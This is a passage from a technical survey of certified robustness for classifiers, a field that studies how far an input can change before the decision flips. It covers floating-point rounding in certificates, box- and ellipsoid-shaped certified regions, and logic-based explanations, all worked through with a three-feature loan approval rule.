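(lower bound on the margin) / (upper bound on the norm of the weights), rounded down.

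The two-digit computer computes our original applicant's margin of 0.4 and norm of 6 exactly. Dividing them gives the interval [0.066, 0.067], and the program reports the lower end, 0.066. For the application with a score of 0.01, adding from left to right gives the intervals [1.5, 1.6], [0.97, 1.1] and [−0.03, 0.1]. The last interval contains both negative and positive scores, so the program certifies nothing.

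With this repair, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded on either count. Jin and colleagues do not report how much the repair shrinks the radius or how much time it adds, but we can estimate both for a linear classifier.

Murray uses a standard error model in which rounding to the nearest number causes a relative error of at most u per operation, where u is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 · 10⁻⁸ in single precision. Always rounding in one direction can double this error. The computed sum of d terms is then wrong by at most about 2du times the sum of their absolute values. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the offset is not too large, that sum of absolute values is at most roughly the sum of the absolute weights. Computing the cube radius involves dividing by the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius shrinks by on the order of 2du. With 1,000 features,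 this is about 2 · 10⁻¹³ in double precision and 10⁻⁴ in single precision. For comparison, one brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004 on the same scale.

The extra running time is also small. For an approved applicant, the program needs only the lower bound on the score and the upper bound on the norm. If it computes only these, it performs no more additions and multiplications than before. The norm is the same for every applicant, so the program computes it once. A general-purpose interval library computes both bounds every time, which takes at least twice as much arithmetic.

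### When the classifier rounds too

Outward rounding gives a sound radius for the rule in exact arithmetic, but the computer that applies the rule also rounds, so it may still refuse an application with a true score of 0.01. Murray tested whether this matters in practice, using the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. That certifier computes with exact fractions, so all the rounding errors came from the networks, which ran in single precision.

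Murray found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. The usual radii for these networks are far larger, such as 0.3 for MNIST. At those radii, a search around ordinary test images found no counterexamples among images with standard pixel values.

The result changed when Murray altered the networks. In the MNIST network, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the combined effect in the output layer, which is a linear classifier of those neurons' values. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, so the certificates stay nearly the same. In single precision, the huge values make the rounding errors about a million times larger, and the subtraction doesn't remove them. The altered network still classified 98.3% of the test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549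 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. A similar change to a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, led to counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

Murray's repair is to subtract bounds on the classifier's rounding errors from the margin. For a two-class linear rule, the test at radius r becomes

computed margin − r · (dual norm of the weights) − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

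where E₁ bounds the error in the score at the input itself, and E₂ bounds the error at every point of the ball around it. E₁ is needed to get from the computed margin to the true one. The dual norm then limits how far the true margin can fall within the ball, and E₂ is needed to get back to what the classifier computes at the changed input. Both bounds hold for every order of addition, so reordering the sums does not invalidate the certificate. Murray leaves fused operations and hardware-specific code to future work.

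How many certificates are lost to the repair depends heavily on the precision and the task. In single precision, the share of MNIST test images with a certificate fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but for CIFAR-10 it fell from 46% to 19%. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment, by comparing it with a double-precision run, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33%. In double precision, the repair removed no certificates, while with 16-bit numbers the method certified nothing. These losses build up over many layers, and a linear rule has only one. Each certificate took a few milliseconds to compute on a laptop.

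### What a formal proof covers

A proof assistant can mechanically check the reasoning about rounding. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, including a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. They prove that the model's basic operations, including addition, multiplication, division and square roots, return the exact result rounded to single precision, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. They also prove that interval operations built on this model enclose the true results. An outward-rounded radius relies on both of these facts.

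The proofs are about the model, so applying them to a particular processor requires assuming that it behaves like the model. This assumption covers the rounding mode, the treatment of extremely small numbers, fused operations, the order of sums and the choice of software library. The proofs also exclude the framework's code for running calculations on graphics processors. George and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly, so a theorem about a deployed classifier would include them as conditions.

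One of their examples is a linear classifier for digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker certified 318 decisions against changes of up to 0.02 in the maximum norm. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average. Running everything in the bit-by-bit model is much slower than using ordinary software. In another example, one stage of a search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in the model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python software. For a set of standard network benchmarks, their checker used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose properties cannot be proved in Lean, so those results depend on the built-in arithmetic being correct.

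### How much the violations matter

Rounding errors will hardly ever cause a practical problem for an ordinary linear rule in double precision, because inputs such as a bank customer's income are not known to 13 decimal places. If the bank uses the corner test to check fixed tolerances, rounding can affect the answer only when the worst-case loss almost exactly equals the margin. Murray failed to find counterexamples for unaltered networks at the usual radii, which also suggests that rounding rarely matters in practice. However, those certificates are conservative and have some slack, while the exact radius of a linear rule has none.

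This reassurance holds only if nobody tries to exploit the errors. People use certificates partly because someone may choose the input to cause harm, and Jin and colleagues found their violations by searching for them. Whoever supplies the weights can also make the errors large enough to produce false certificates, as Murray did by altering networks. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic returns almost the same results for the altered network as for the original, so its user cannot tell which certificates are false and cannot treat any particular applicant's certificate as proof.

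Outward rounding takes so little computation for a linear rule that there is hardly any reason to omit it. Bounds on the classifier's own rounding errors matter most when the classifier runs in low precision or its weights come from someone the user does not trust.

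## Boxes with a different width for each feature

A box with half-width e_i for each feature i passes the corner test if the sum of the terms |w_i|e_i is at most the margin. A cube has the same half-width for every feature, so it divides the margin in proportion to the sizes of the weights. For our applicant, whose margin is 0.4, the largest safe cube uses 0.2 for income, 0.133 for savings and 0.067 for debt. Any other way of dividing up the 0.4 also gives a safe box that touches the boundary at its worst corner. None of these boxes contains another, because giving one feature more room means giving another less. Which box is largest depends on how size is measured.

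### Three measures of size

The smallest half-width of a box is the half-width of the largest cube around the input that fits inside the box. It is the only one of the three measures that is a certified radius in the maximum norm, and the largest cube around the input that fits inside the decision region maximises it.

A box's volume is the product of its side lengths, so the volume can grow even as the smallest half-width shrinks, if the box widens enough in other features.

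Weighted widths take into account how much room each feature needs. One way to choose them is to divide each half-width by a tolerance for that feature and maximise the smallest of these ratios. The bank's tolerances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 use 0.26 of the applicant's 0.4 margin, so the bank can multiply all three by 0.4/0.26 = 1.54 before the box reaches the boundary. This gives the rescaled cube from the discussion of separate tolerances. Maximising the sum of the half-widths, each multiplied by a number c_i for its importance, works badly. Each unit of margin used on feature i adds 1/|w_i| to its half-width and c_i/|w_i| to the sum, so the sum is largest when the whole margin is used on the feature with the highest c_i/|w_i|. If all three features are equally important, that feature is debt, and the box has no width in income or savings.

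The four resulting boxes look like this if we ignore the domain:

| What the box maximises | Half-widths (income, savings, debt) | Smallest half-width | Volume relative to the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest half-width | 0.067, 0.067, 0.067 | 0.067 | 1 |
| Volume | 0.044, 0.067, 0.133 | 0.044 | 1.33 |
| Smallest ratio to the tolerance | 0.031, 0.077, 0.154 | 0.031 | 1.23 |
| Sum of the half-widths | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

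### The symmetric box of largest volume

Let s_i = |w_i|e_i be the part of the margin that goes to feature i. The product of the half-widths is then

e₁e₂…e_d = s₁s₂…s_d / (|w₁||w₂|…|w_d|).

The denominator is the same for every box, so the task is to maximise the product of the shares while their sum stays at m. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. Each feature therefore gets m/d, which gives

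e_i = m / (d|w_i|).

For the applicant, each feature gets 0.133 of the margin, and the half-widths are 0.133/3 = 0.044, 0.133/2 = 0.067 and 0.133/1 = 0.133.

The same inequality, applied to the weights, shows how much volume the box gains. Its volume is that of the cube multiplied by

(arithmetic mean of the |w_i| / geometric mean of the |w_i|)^d.

In the loan rule, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is 1.82. The gain is therefore about 10% per feature, or a factor of 4/3 in volume over the three features. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the two means are equal and the cube already has the largest volume. The gain grows as the weights become more unequal.

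However, unequal weights also reduce the certified radius, which is the box's smallest half-width. This half-width belongs to the feature with the largest absolute weight, and it equals the cube's half-width multiplied by the ratio of the mean absolute weight to the largest. Here the ratio is 2/3, so the radius falls from 0.067 to 0.044. As one weight grows much larger than the others, the ratio approaches 1/d.

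The largest-volume box has an advantage when the choice of units is arbitrary. Suppose the bank starts recording debt on a scale from 0 to 10. The weight of debt becomes −0.1, and all decisions stay the same. The cube's half-width becomes 0.4/5.1 = 0.078, but for debt this is only 0.0078 on the old scale, down from 0.067. The largest-volume box has a half-width of 1.33 for debt on the new scale, which is still 0.133 on the old scale. Changing the units multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor, so the largest box remains the largest.

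However, the widths of this box don't depend on how large the errors are likely to be. Debt gets three times the width of income because its weight is a third as large. That would be a poor choice if the debt figure came from a reliable register and the income figure from the applicant's own estimate.

With several classes, one maximises the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, subject to one linear inequality per rival that keeps the box within the margin over that rival. Standard software solves this convex optimisation problem quickly, but there is no simple formula if more than one rival limits the box. In the example with three outcomes, the box above uses only 0.044 of the margin of 0.2 over "refer to a clerk", so "refuse" is the only rival that limits it and the box stays the same.

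### Features with little or no weight

The formula fails if a feature has zero weight. Changing that feature doesn't affect the classifier's score, so the box's volume has no upper limit if inputs can be any real numbers. We can fix this by letting the feature take every value in the domain and dividing the margin among the other features.

Very small weights cause a similar problem. If the weight of debt were −0.001, a third of the margin would give debt a half-width of 133, although debt only ranges from 0 to 1. To avoid using margin on width outside the domain, one can divide the margin equally, stop each feature at the edge of the domain if its share would take it further, and divide the leftover margin equally among the remaining features, repeating the last two steps until no further feature reaches an edge.

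The applicant's savings need this correction because they can fall by only 0.05, which uses 0.10 of the margin, less than the equal share of 0.133. Income and debt then get 0.15 each, and the half-widths become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. In this case the correction also raises the smallest half-width, from 0.044 to 0.05.

### Different widths in the two directions

The boxes so far extend equally far in both directions, although the corner test involves only the harmful one. The harmless walls can therefore move out to the edge of the domain for free. Let g_i be the distance to that edge and h_i the half-width in the harmful direction. The task is then to maximise

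(g₁ + h₁)(g₂ + h₂)…(g_d + h_d), subject to |w₁|h₁ + … + |w_d|h_d ≤ m,

where no h_i may go beyond the domain. The applicant's harmless distances are 0.4 for income, 0.95 for savings and 0.5 for debt.

To find the best division, we can compare how much a little extra margin would add to the logarithm of the volume. For feature i, the rate is 1/(|w_i|(g_i + h_i)). It starts at 0.83 for income, 0.53 for savings and 2 for debt. Even after debt has taken the whole margin, its rate is still 1.11, so the other two features get nothing. The largest-volume box that contains the applicant is therefore

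income from 0.6 to 1, savings from 0.05 to 1, debt from 0 to 0.9.

The box fills 34% of the domain and covers more than two-fifths of the approval region, which fills 81%. But the applicant lies on two of the box's harmful walls, so the box certifies a radius of zero, although the true radius is 0.075.

A symmetric box with positive volume protects every feature, because a half-width of zero would make the volume zero. If the box has a separate length on the harmless side, that length keeps the volume positive even when a feature has no protection.

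One solution is to require a certain radius first and then maximise the volume with the remaining margin. A radius of 0.05 uses 0.30 of the margin, and the remaining 0.10 adds the most volume when it is used to widen the range for debt. The resulting box is the clerk's earlier rule, which requires an income of at least 0.55 and a debt of at most 0.65, and it fills 29% of the domain. If we require the full radius of 0.075, the limits become 0.525 for income and 0.575 for debt, and the box fills 27%. Requiring the full radius instead of none therefore reduces the volume by only a fifth.

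The right objective depends on the purpose of the box. Maximising the smallest half-width, in units of the expected error if that is known, makes sense for guarding against errors or manipulation. Maximising volume is reasonable for a rule meant to cover many applicants, and the box may then not need to be built around a particular applicant. A third approach is to widen the box one feature at a time, in an order the user chooses.

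### Non-uniform boxes for neural networks

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the symmetric box of largest volume around an input to a neural network. They maximise the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, while requiring the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by at least a small constant throughout the box.

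The algorithm cannot compute the exact range of a network's scores, so it uses bounds on them. The lower bound for the correct class must exceed the upper bound for every other class. Bounding the scores separately makes these boxes conservative, as it did in the three-outcome example, where it reduced the cube from 0.067 to 0.04. The search uses gradient descent with a penalty for breaking the condition. The algorithm then shrinks all the half-widths by 1% at a time until the condition holds, so the final box is sound with respect to the bounds.

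They first tried the method on points in a square, where they could draw the boxes and see that they covered more area than the corresponding cubes. They then used three sets of images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each set, they trained some networks in the ordinary way and others on images that an attack had altered by up to 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. To compare a box with a cube, they took the geometric mean of its half-widths, which is the half-width of a cube with the same volume. These are their averages over the test images, with the MNIST networks that had 300 neurons per layer:

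| Images and training | Half-width of the cube | Geometric mean for the box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, with attacks | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with attacks | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, with attacks | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

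Training with attacks enlarged the boxes much more than the cubes. Liu and colleagues explain that the robust networks' outputs hardly depend on some pixels, so the boxes can extend far in those directions with little reduction in their other widths. In one MNIST image, some half-widths reached about 0.4, four times the size of the changes used in training. This fits the formula for linear rules, where the gain in volume is largest when the weights are very unequal. For the SVHN network, the larger boxes came with a drop in accuracy from 84.3% to 78.2%.

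The geometric mean is not a certified radius, so a mean of 0.1404 does not guarantee that every pixel can change by 0.14 at once. The averages do not show the smallest half-width. The networks are small by today's standards, so the comparison between cubes and boxes is now more informative than their absolute sizes.

Liu and colleagues also point out that if the decision boundary is linear, the largest-volume boxes around all inputs have the same shape. This follows from the formula above, in which the half-widths are inversely proportional to the weights and the margin only sets the scale. (Near the edge of the domain, the correction for small rooms can change the shape.) They found that boxes for networks also have similar shapes. The average similarity between boxes around different MNIST images was 0.977 for the ordinary network in the table and 0.996 for the robust one, where 1 means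 identical proportions. They therefore suggest using the shape to measure how robust each feature is for the model as a whole. For a linear rule, this measure contains no information beyond the weights.

### Asymmetric boxes and the dispute about shape

*Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, extends this approach with Amoeba, a method that lets the box extend by different distances above and below the input's value for each feature. Amoeba maximises the sum of the logarithms of the box's full side lengths. In the paper's example, a single feature lies between 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and the input is at 0.3. The largest symmetric interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the largest asymmetric one from 0 to 0.5. The second interval is a quarter longer, but the input is 0.2 from the boundary in both cases, so the extra length provides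 no extra protection.

For one ordinary Fashion-MNIST network, the mean width of Amoeba's boxes was 1.41 times that of the cubes and 1.33 times that of Liu and colleagues' boxes. The Amoeba paper raises these ratios to the power 784, the number of pixels in each image, and describes the result as a great gain. Amoeba needed little extra computation. On one MNIST network, it took 1.51 seconds per image, compared with 1.41 for symmetric boxes and 1.26 for cubes.

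Amoeba uses the objective that put our applicant on the wall of the box. This objective allows a feature's harmful half-width to shrink almost to zero if using the margin on other features gives the box more volume. The optimisation problem as stated also does not confine the box to the domain, so for a linear rule the harmless walls could move outward without limit and no largest box would exist.

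Li and colleagues question the finding that boxes around different images have nearly the same shape. The similarity measure depends mainly on the large half-widths, while the pixels that matter most for the decision have small ones. They therefore measured how much change it takes to turn one pattern of widths into another. For a robust convolutional network on MNIST, this averaged 0.057, more than the 0.045 they measured between images of different digits. The original measure still gave a similarity of 0.92. Their objection seems sound for networks, but it does not affect linear rules, for which the common shape follows from the formula.

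### Requiring one region to contain another

Later work applied the same idea to randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is equally strong in every feature, the certified region is a Euclidean ball. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) varies the strength of the noise between features, so the region is an ellipsoid.

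They propose calling one certificate superior to another only if its region strictly contains the other's. Volume then measures how much larger the region is. Their method maximises the ellipsoid's volume while keeping its shortest half-axis at least as long as the radius of the best ball. This constraint is the same kind of safeguard as the minimum radius in the loan example.

For a linear rule, requiring the box to contain the best cube would leave nothing to gain from symmetric boxes. The cube already uses the whole margin, so no half-width can grow unless another falls below the cube's radius. The only exceptions are features that have zero weight or cannot move further in the harmful direction without leaving the domain. A larger box that contains the cube can still exist if it may extend further in one direction than the other along each feature, because extending it in the harmless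 direction uses no margin. Networks leave more room for improvement because their curved boundaries may be far away in some directions and close in others.

On CIFAR-10 networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, the average certified radius was 0.722 with fixed noise and 1.117 with noise that was equal across features but tuned for each image. The ellipsoids had an average "proxy radius" (the radius of a ball with the same volume) of 1.772. The largest balls inside them had an average radius of 1.449. These balls could be larger than the previous best because changing the noise also changes the smoothed classifier.

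Tuning the noise for each image, however, effectively gives every image its own classifier, so the certified regions of two images with different classes may overlap. Eiras and colleagues therefore store all earlier inputs with their regions, and they shrink the new region or decline to answer if there is a conflict. Decisions can then depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, object that this makes it unclear which classifier the certificate is about, and that the certificates are invalid without the stored inputs. Boxes for a linear rule avoid this problem because the classifier stays fixed and only the box depends on the input.

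### Volume in high dimensions

Pfrommer and colleagues call volume the natural way to measure, with a single number, a region that extends further in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues argue that a larger volume means a closer approximation to the decision region, because the certified region lies inside it. Both arguments make sense if the aim is to describe the decision region. As a measure of robustness at one input, volume becomes harder to interpret as the number of features grows.

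Volumes are hard to compare because tiny differences per feature multiply into enormous ratios. The gain of 5% per pixel for the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁷. Pfrommer and colleagues report an even larger ratio. Their method projects each image onto a few hundred directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and applies smoothing there. Changes perpendicular to these directions have no effect, much like changes to a feature with zero weight. The certified region is therefore infinite, and they measure only the part inside the domain. On CIFAR-10, the median volume of this part was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ of the domain, compared with 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ for ANCER without the stored inputs. This ratio of 10⁷⁰⁶ corresponds to a factor of 1.7 for each of the 3,072 values in an image.

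A box can also have a large volume while giving one feature almost no protection. For example, if one half-width of a 784-dimensional cube is reduced from 0.05 to 0.000001 and the other 783 are increased by 10%, the volume grows by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Yet changing that one feature by 0.000002 from the center of the box is enough to leave it. The geometric mean of the half-widths is easier to read than the volume but has the same problem, so a report of either should also give the smallest half-width.

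Inside the domain, a region's volume is the share of uniformly random inputs that fall in it. Real inputs are rarely uniform, so a bank that wants its box to cover many applicants would do better to count the past applicants inside the box than to measure its volume.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends the guarantees for equal noise to noise that varies between features. It notes that the largest ball inside the resulting certified region gives a valid radius but leaves out the rest of the region, so it also compares volumes. It calls finding a general metric "an important but challenging problem".

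*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) uses a region that already takes the domain into account. It divides the change in each feature by the distance to the domain's edge in that direction, and the sum of these fractions may not exceed a limit t. With k features, the region's volume is tᵏ/k! times the volume of the domain. This holds wherever the input lies, even close to a corner, where the region leaves hardly any room towards the nearby edges.

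## Ranges of feature values that guarantee a decision

A bank may have to explain its decision to an applicant. One kind of explanation lists a few facts about the application that guarantee the decision on their own. Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to prove such statements about classifiers, first used exact values, such as "income is 0.6", and later widened them to ranges. These ranges form a box inside the decision region. The researchers usually aim for a short explanation that applies to many people, so the box may give little information about how robust the decision is.

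### From fixed values to ranges

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take within the domain. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver looks for an input that agrees with the remaining fixed values but receives another class. If none exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation.

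For a two-class linear rule, simple arithmetic can replace the solver. Freeing a feature lowers the worst-case score by its absolute weight times the distance to the edge of the domain in the harmful direction. For our applicant at (0.6, 0.05, 0.5), the drop is 1.8 for income, 0.1 for savings and 0.5 for debt. The margin is 0.4, so only savings can be free. The explanation is "income is 0.6 and debt is 0.5", and a margin of 0.3 remains even if savings are zero.

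Some applicants have several explanations. An application at (0.7, 0.8, 0.5) has a margin of 2.2, and freeing income, savings and debt can reduce it by up to 2.1, 1.6 and 0.5 respectively. If the procedure tries income first, it frees income and must keep both savings and debt. If it tries income last, it frees savings and debt and keeps only income. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is shorter. For a two-class linear rule, starting with the features that reduce the margin least always gives a shortest explanation, because it frees as many features as the margin allows.

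This shortcut can fail for linear rules that give no decision when the score lies between two thresholds. Explaining such a result requires showing that the score must stay between them. Letting a feature vary may raise the highest possible score only slightly but greatly reduce the lowest, or the reverse. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) finds the shortest explanation by integer programming, which is optimisation over whole-number choices such as whether to fix a feature.

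An abductive explanation is a box that has zero width in the fixed features and spans the whole domain in the others. Our applicant's explanation therefore does not apply to someone with an income of 0.61. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024) replace each fixed value with a set of values that includes the original one. Every combination of allowed values must receive the same class, and no set can be enlarged without breaking this requirement. If the sets are ranges, the combinations form a box, and this box must lie inside the decision region.

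Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that the definition also permits sets with gaps. For a two-class linear rule, a set with a gap can always be enlarged, because if one value of a feature is safe, so is every less harmful value.

The guarantee applies only to the predicted class, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* notes that the model's confidence can vary among the inputs that an explanation covers. Applicants with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5 score between 0.3 and 2.3, depending on their savings. Widening the ranges as far as possible adds applicants who score exactly zero.

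### Onestep and Twostep

Izza and colleagues widen the ranges by moving one bound outwards in small steps and checking the decision after each step. Small steps require many checks, but large steps can leave the bound well short of the decision boundary. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) calculate each bound directly. They apply their method to linear support vector classifiers and small neural networks.

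For a linear classifier, each bound requires one linear programme. For the lower bound on our applicant's income, the programme finds the highest income, up to 0.6, at which the bank could refuse. It keeps debt at 0.5 and lets savings take any value in the domain. In the worst case, savings are zero and the bank refuses if income is below 0.5. The lower bound is this value plus a tiny safety distance ε. If there is no refusal between the applicant's income and the edge of the domain, the range extends to that edge, as it does for the upper bound here. The programme solves the corner test for a single half-width, which is the remaining margin divided by the absolute weight, or 0.3/3 = 0.1.

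Their first method, Onestep, does this one feature at a time, keeping the ranges it has already found. If it starts with income, the half-width of 0.1 uses up the whole remaining margin. Debt can then fall to 0 but cannot rise above 0.5. Ignoring ε, the resulting explanation is "income is at least 0.5 and debt is at most 0.5".

For any two-class linear rule, the first feature to be widened uses up almost all of the remaining margin. A feature is in the abductive explanation only because letting it vary over its whole domain could use up more than that margin, so its range reaches the decision boundary before the edge of the domain. The other features can then move toward the boundary only by the small amount that ε leaves. One of the paper's examples is an iris flower with a sepal width of 3.4, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.3. Onestep lets the sepal width fall to 2.51 but keeps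 the upper bounds for petal length and width at the flower's own values.

The second method, Twostep, makes two passes. In the first pass, each feature gets only a fraction p of the width that it could take. In the second, each feature in turn expands as far as it can. With p = 0.5, our applicant's ranges develop as follows:

1. Income could take a harmful half-width of 0.1 and gets 0.05, which uses 0.15 of the margin.
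2. Debt could take the remaining 0.15 and gets 0.075, which leaves 0.075 of the margin unused.
3. In the second pass, income takes the unused margin and grows by 0.075/3 = 0.025, to 0.075.
4. Debt cannot grow any further and stays at 0.075.

The explanation is now "income is at least 0.525 and debt is at most 0.575". Its box certifies a radius of 0.075, which is the exact radius within the domain.

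This calculation follows the paper's pseudocode, which uses the reduced range of each feature to calculate the next one. The printed equations for the first pass use the full ranges instead. With those equations, debt's range would not widen in the first pass, income's range would regain the rest of its width in the second, and Twostep would return the same box as Onestep, so implementations should follow the pseudocode.

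The two half-widths happen to be equal because income gets three times debt's share of the margin (75% against 25%) and also has three times its weight. If an explanation has k features, the first pass gives the j-th feature a share p(1 − p)^(j−1) of the remaining margin, and the second pass gives the unused share, (1 − p)^k, to the first feature. The shares fall quickly for later features. With ten features and p = 0.5, the last one gets 0.1% of the margin.

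### Coverage in experiments

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets with between 4 and 34 features. They trained each classifier on a quarter of the data and explained its decisions on the rest. Their main measure was coverage, the number of instances in the dataset that fall inside an explanation's ranges. The table gives the average coverage for some of the datasets, each with the value of p that changed it most:

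| Classifier and dataset | Features | Onestep | Twostep | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, banknotes | 4 | 36.0 | 51.0 | +41.6% |
| Linear, diabetes | 8 | 12.1 | 15.5 | +28.6% |
| Linear, students' knowledge | 5 | 38.3 | 37.8 | −1.4% |
| Linear, radar signals | 34 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Neural network, glass | 9 | 1.46 | 2.52 | +72.6% |

The paper's main figures, 72.60% more coverage and 55.65% more computing time, both come from the neural network on the glass data with p = 0.25. The coverage figure is the largest average for any single dataset, although the abstract describes it as an average across datasets. The gain amounts to only about one additional instance per explanation. In that case, computing time rose from 0.34 to 0.52 seconds. In the slowest case, a neural network on the radar data, it rose by 156%, from 1.9 to 4.9 seconds. Linear classifiers took less than 0.15 seconds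 on average with either method.

Results for individual explanations vary far more than the averages. For the linear classifier on banknotes with p = 0.25, Twostep's explanations covered from 66% fewer to 5,000% more instances than Onestep's.

The average width of the ranges hardly changed, even where coverage rose a lot. On the banknote data, the average width grew by 0.4%, and on the iris data it fell by 1.2% while coverage rose by 17%. An instance has to satisfy every range, so a single range that ends at the input's own value can exclude many similar instances. Widening that range can raise coverage even if the other ranges narrow.

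Neither method helped much when there were many features. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the linear classifiers' explanations covered between 1.0 and 2.2 instances on average, which means many explanations covered only the input itself. Rocha Filho and colleagues list this loss of coverage as a limitation of their methods.

### Why the order matters

Processing the features in a different order gives a different box. These are the results for our applicant, with savings free in every case:

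| Method and order | Income at least | Debt at most | Certified radius | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep, income first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| Onestep, debt first | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 32% |
| Twostep, income first | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.075 | 27% |
| Twostep, debt first | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.025 | 31% |

None of these boxes can grow further, because the worst corner of each already scores zero. But they differ in volume, and two certify no radius. Kolárik and colleagues observe that the features earliest in the order usually get the widest ranges, and that the volume is typically not the largest possible.

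Even the best order can miss the largest box. The largest box that contains the applicant, which also certifies a radius of zero, fills 34% of the domain but requires savings of at least 0.05. The abductive explanation already allows any value of savings, so widening its other ranges cannot produce that box.

One can also search for the largest box directly. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) does this for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, which divide the domain into finitely many cells, each with a constant decision. One solver proposes the largest box around the input that it has not yet ruled out. A second solver looks for an input in that box with a different class. If it finds one, the first solver rules out every box that contains the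 counterexample's cell and proposes the next largest. The first box without a counterexample is therefore the largest one that guarantees the decision. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

On random forests for 12 datasets, the average share of the domain that these boxes covered was 1.02 to 10.7 times that of ordinary inflated explanations, depending on the dataset. It was at least twice as large on half the datasets. For one input, the ratio was 6,350. Ordinary explanations took less than a second to compute on average, while the fastest version of the search for these boxes took between 0.14 seconds and a little over three minutes across the datasets.

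For a linear rule with known weights, finding the largest box is a convex optimisation problem that can be solved without testing the rule at many points. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) considers functions that can only be evaluated at chosen points. It proves that even approximating the largest box can then take a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features. With 30 features, the bound is on the order of 155 million. The paper's practical method gives a statistical guarantee instead, for example that with 99% confidence at least 99% of the box is correct. It also widens the sides in the order that adds the most volume, which gave better results than a random order.

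### Confined regions

So far, a decision that stays the same has been desirable, but it can be a serious problem for someone the bank has refused. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for groups of people who cannot obtain a better decision whatever they do. They first specify which actions are permitted, for example that age can only increase. A region is confined if nobody in it can reach the desired outcome through a permitted action.

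A box of refused applicants is not necessarily confined, since some of them may be able to improve their application enough to be approved. Suppose that within a year an applicant can raise savings by up to 0.3 and reduce debt by up to 0.3, but cannot change income. Consider the box of applicants with income of at most 0.1, savings of at most 0.1 and debt of at least 0.5. The best-placed applicant in this box can reach savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.2. Approval requires 3 · income + 2 · savings − debt to be at least 1, but this applicant reaches only 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the box is confined. This is in effect the corner test with permitted actions in place of errors.

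ReVer finds such boxes for linear classifiers. The limits of the box, the limits on actions and the condition for approval are all linear inequalities, and the box is confined if no values satisfy all of them. By Farkas' lemma, this happens exactly when one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. In the example, the multipliers for the limits are the absolute values of the weights, and the contradiction is that a sum of at most 0.9 would have to be at least 1. ReVer searches for the box and the multipliers together, which makes the problem quadratic, but it took less than five seconds on average for each dataset.

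Lawless and colleagues compared this with checking individual people. In one credit dataset, they examined 155 groups of applicants who shared characteristics that cannot change. When they checked only the people in the training data, everyone appeared able to obtain the better outcome in 91.6% of the groups. Using ReVer, they proved that this was true in only 54.2%. Another 37.4% of the groups contained possible applicants who could not obtain the better outcome but were not in the training data.

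They also examined a public scoring system that Pennsylvania developed to predict reoffending for use in sentencing. It has 37 features and classifies people with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They treated age and gender as fixed and let all other features change, including criminal history. ReVer found two confined regions, defined by age and gender, in which nobody could be classified as low-risk. The audit needed only the published scoring rule.

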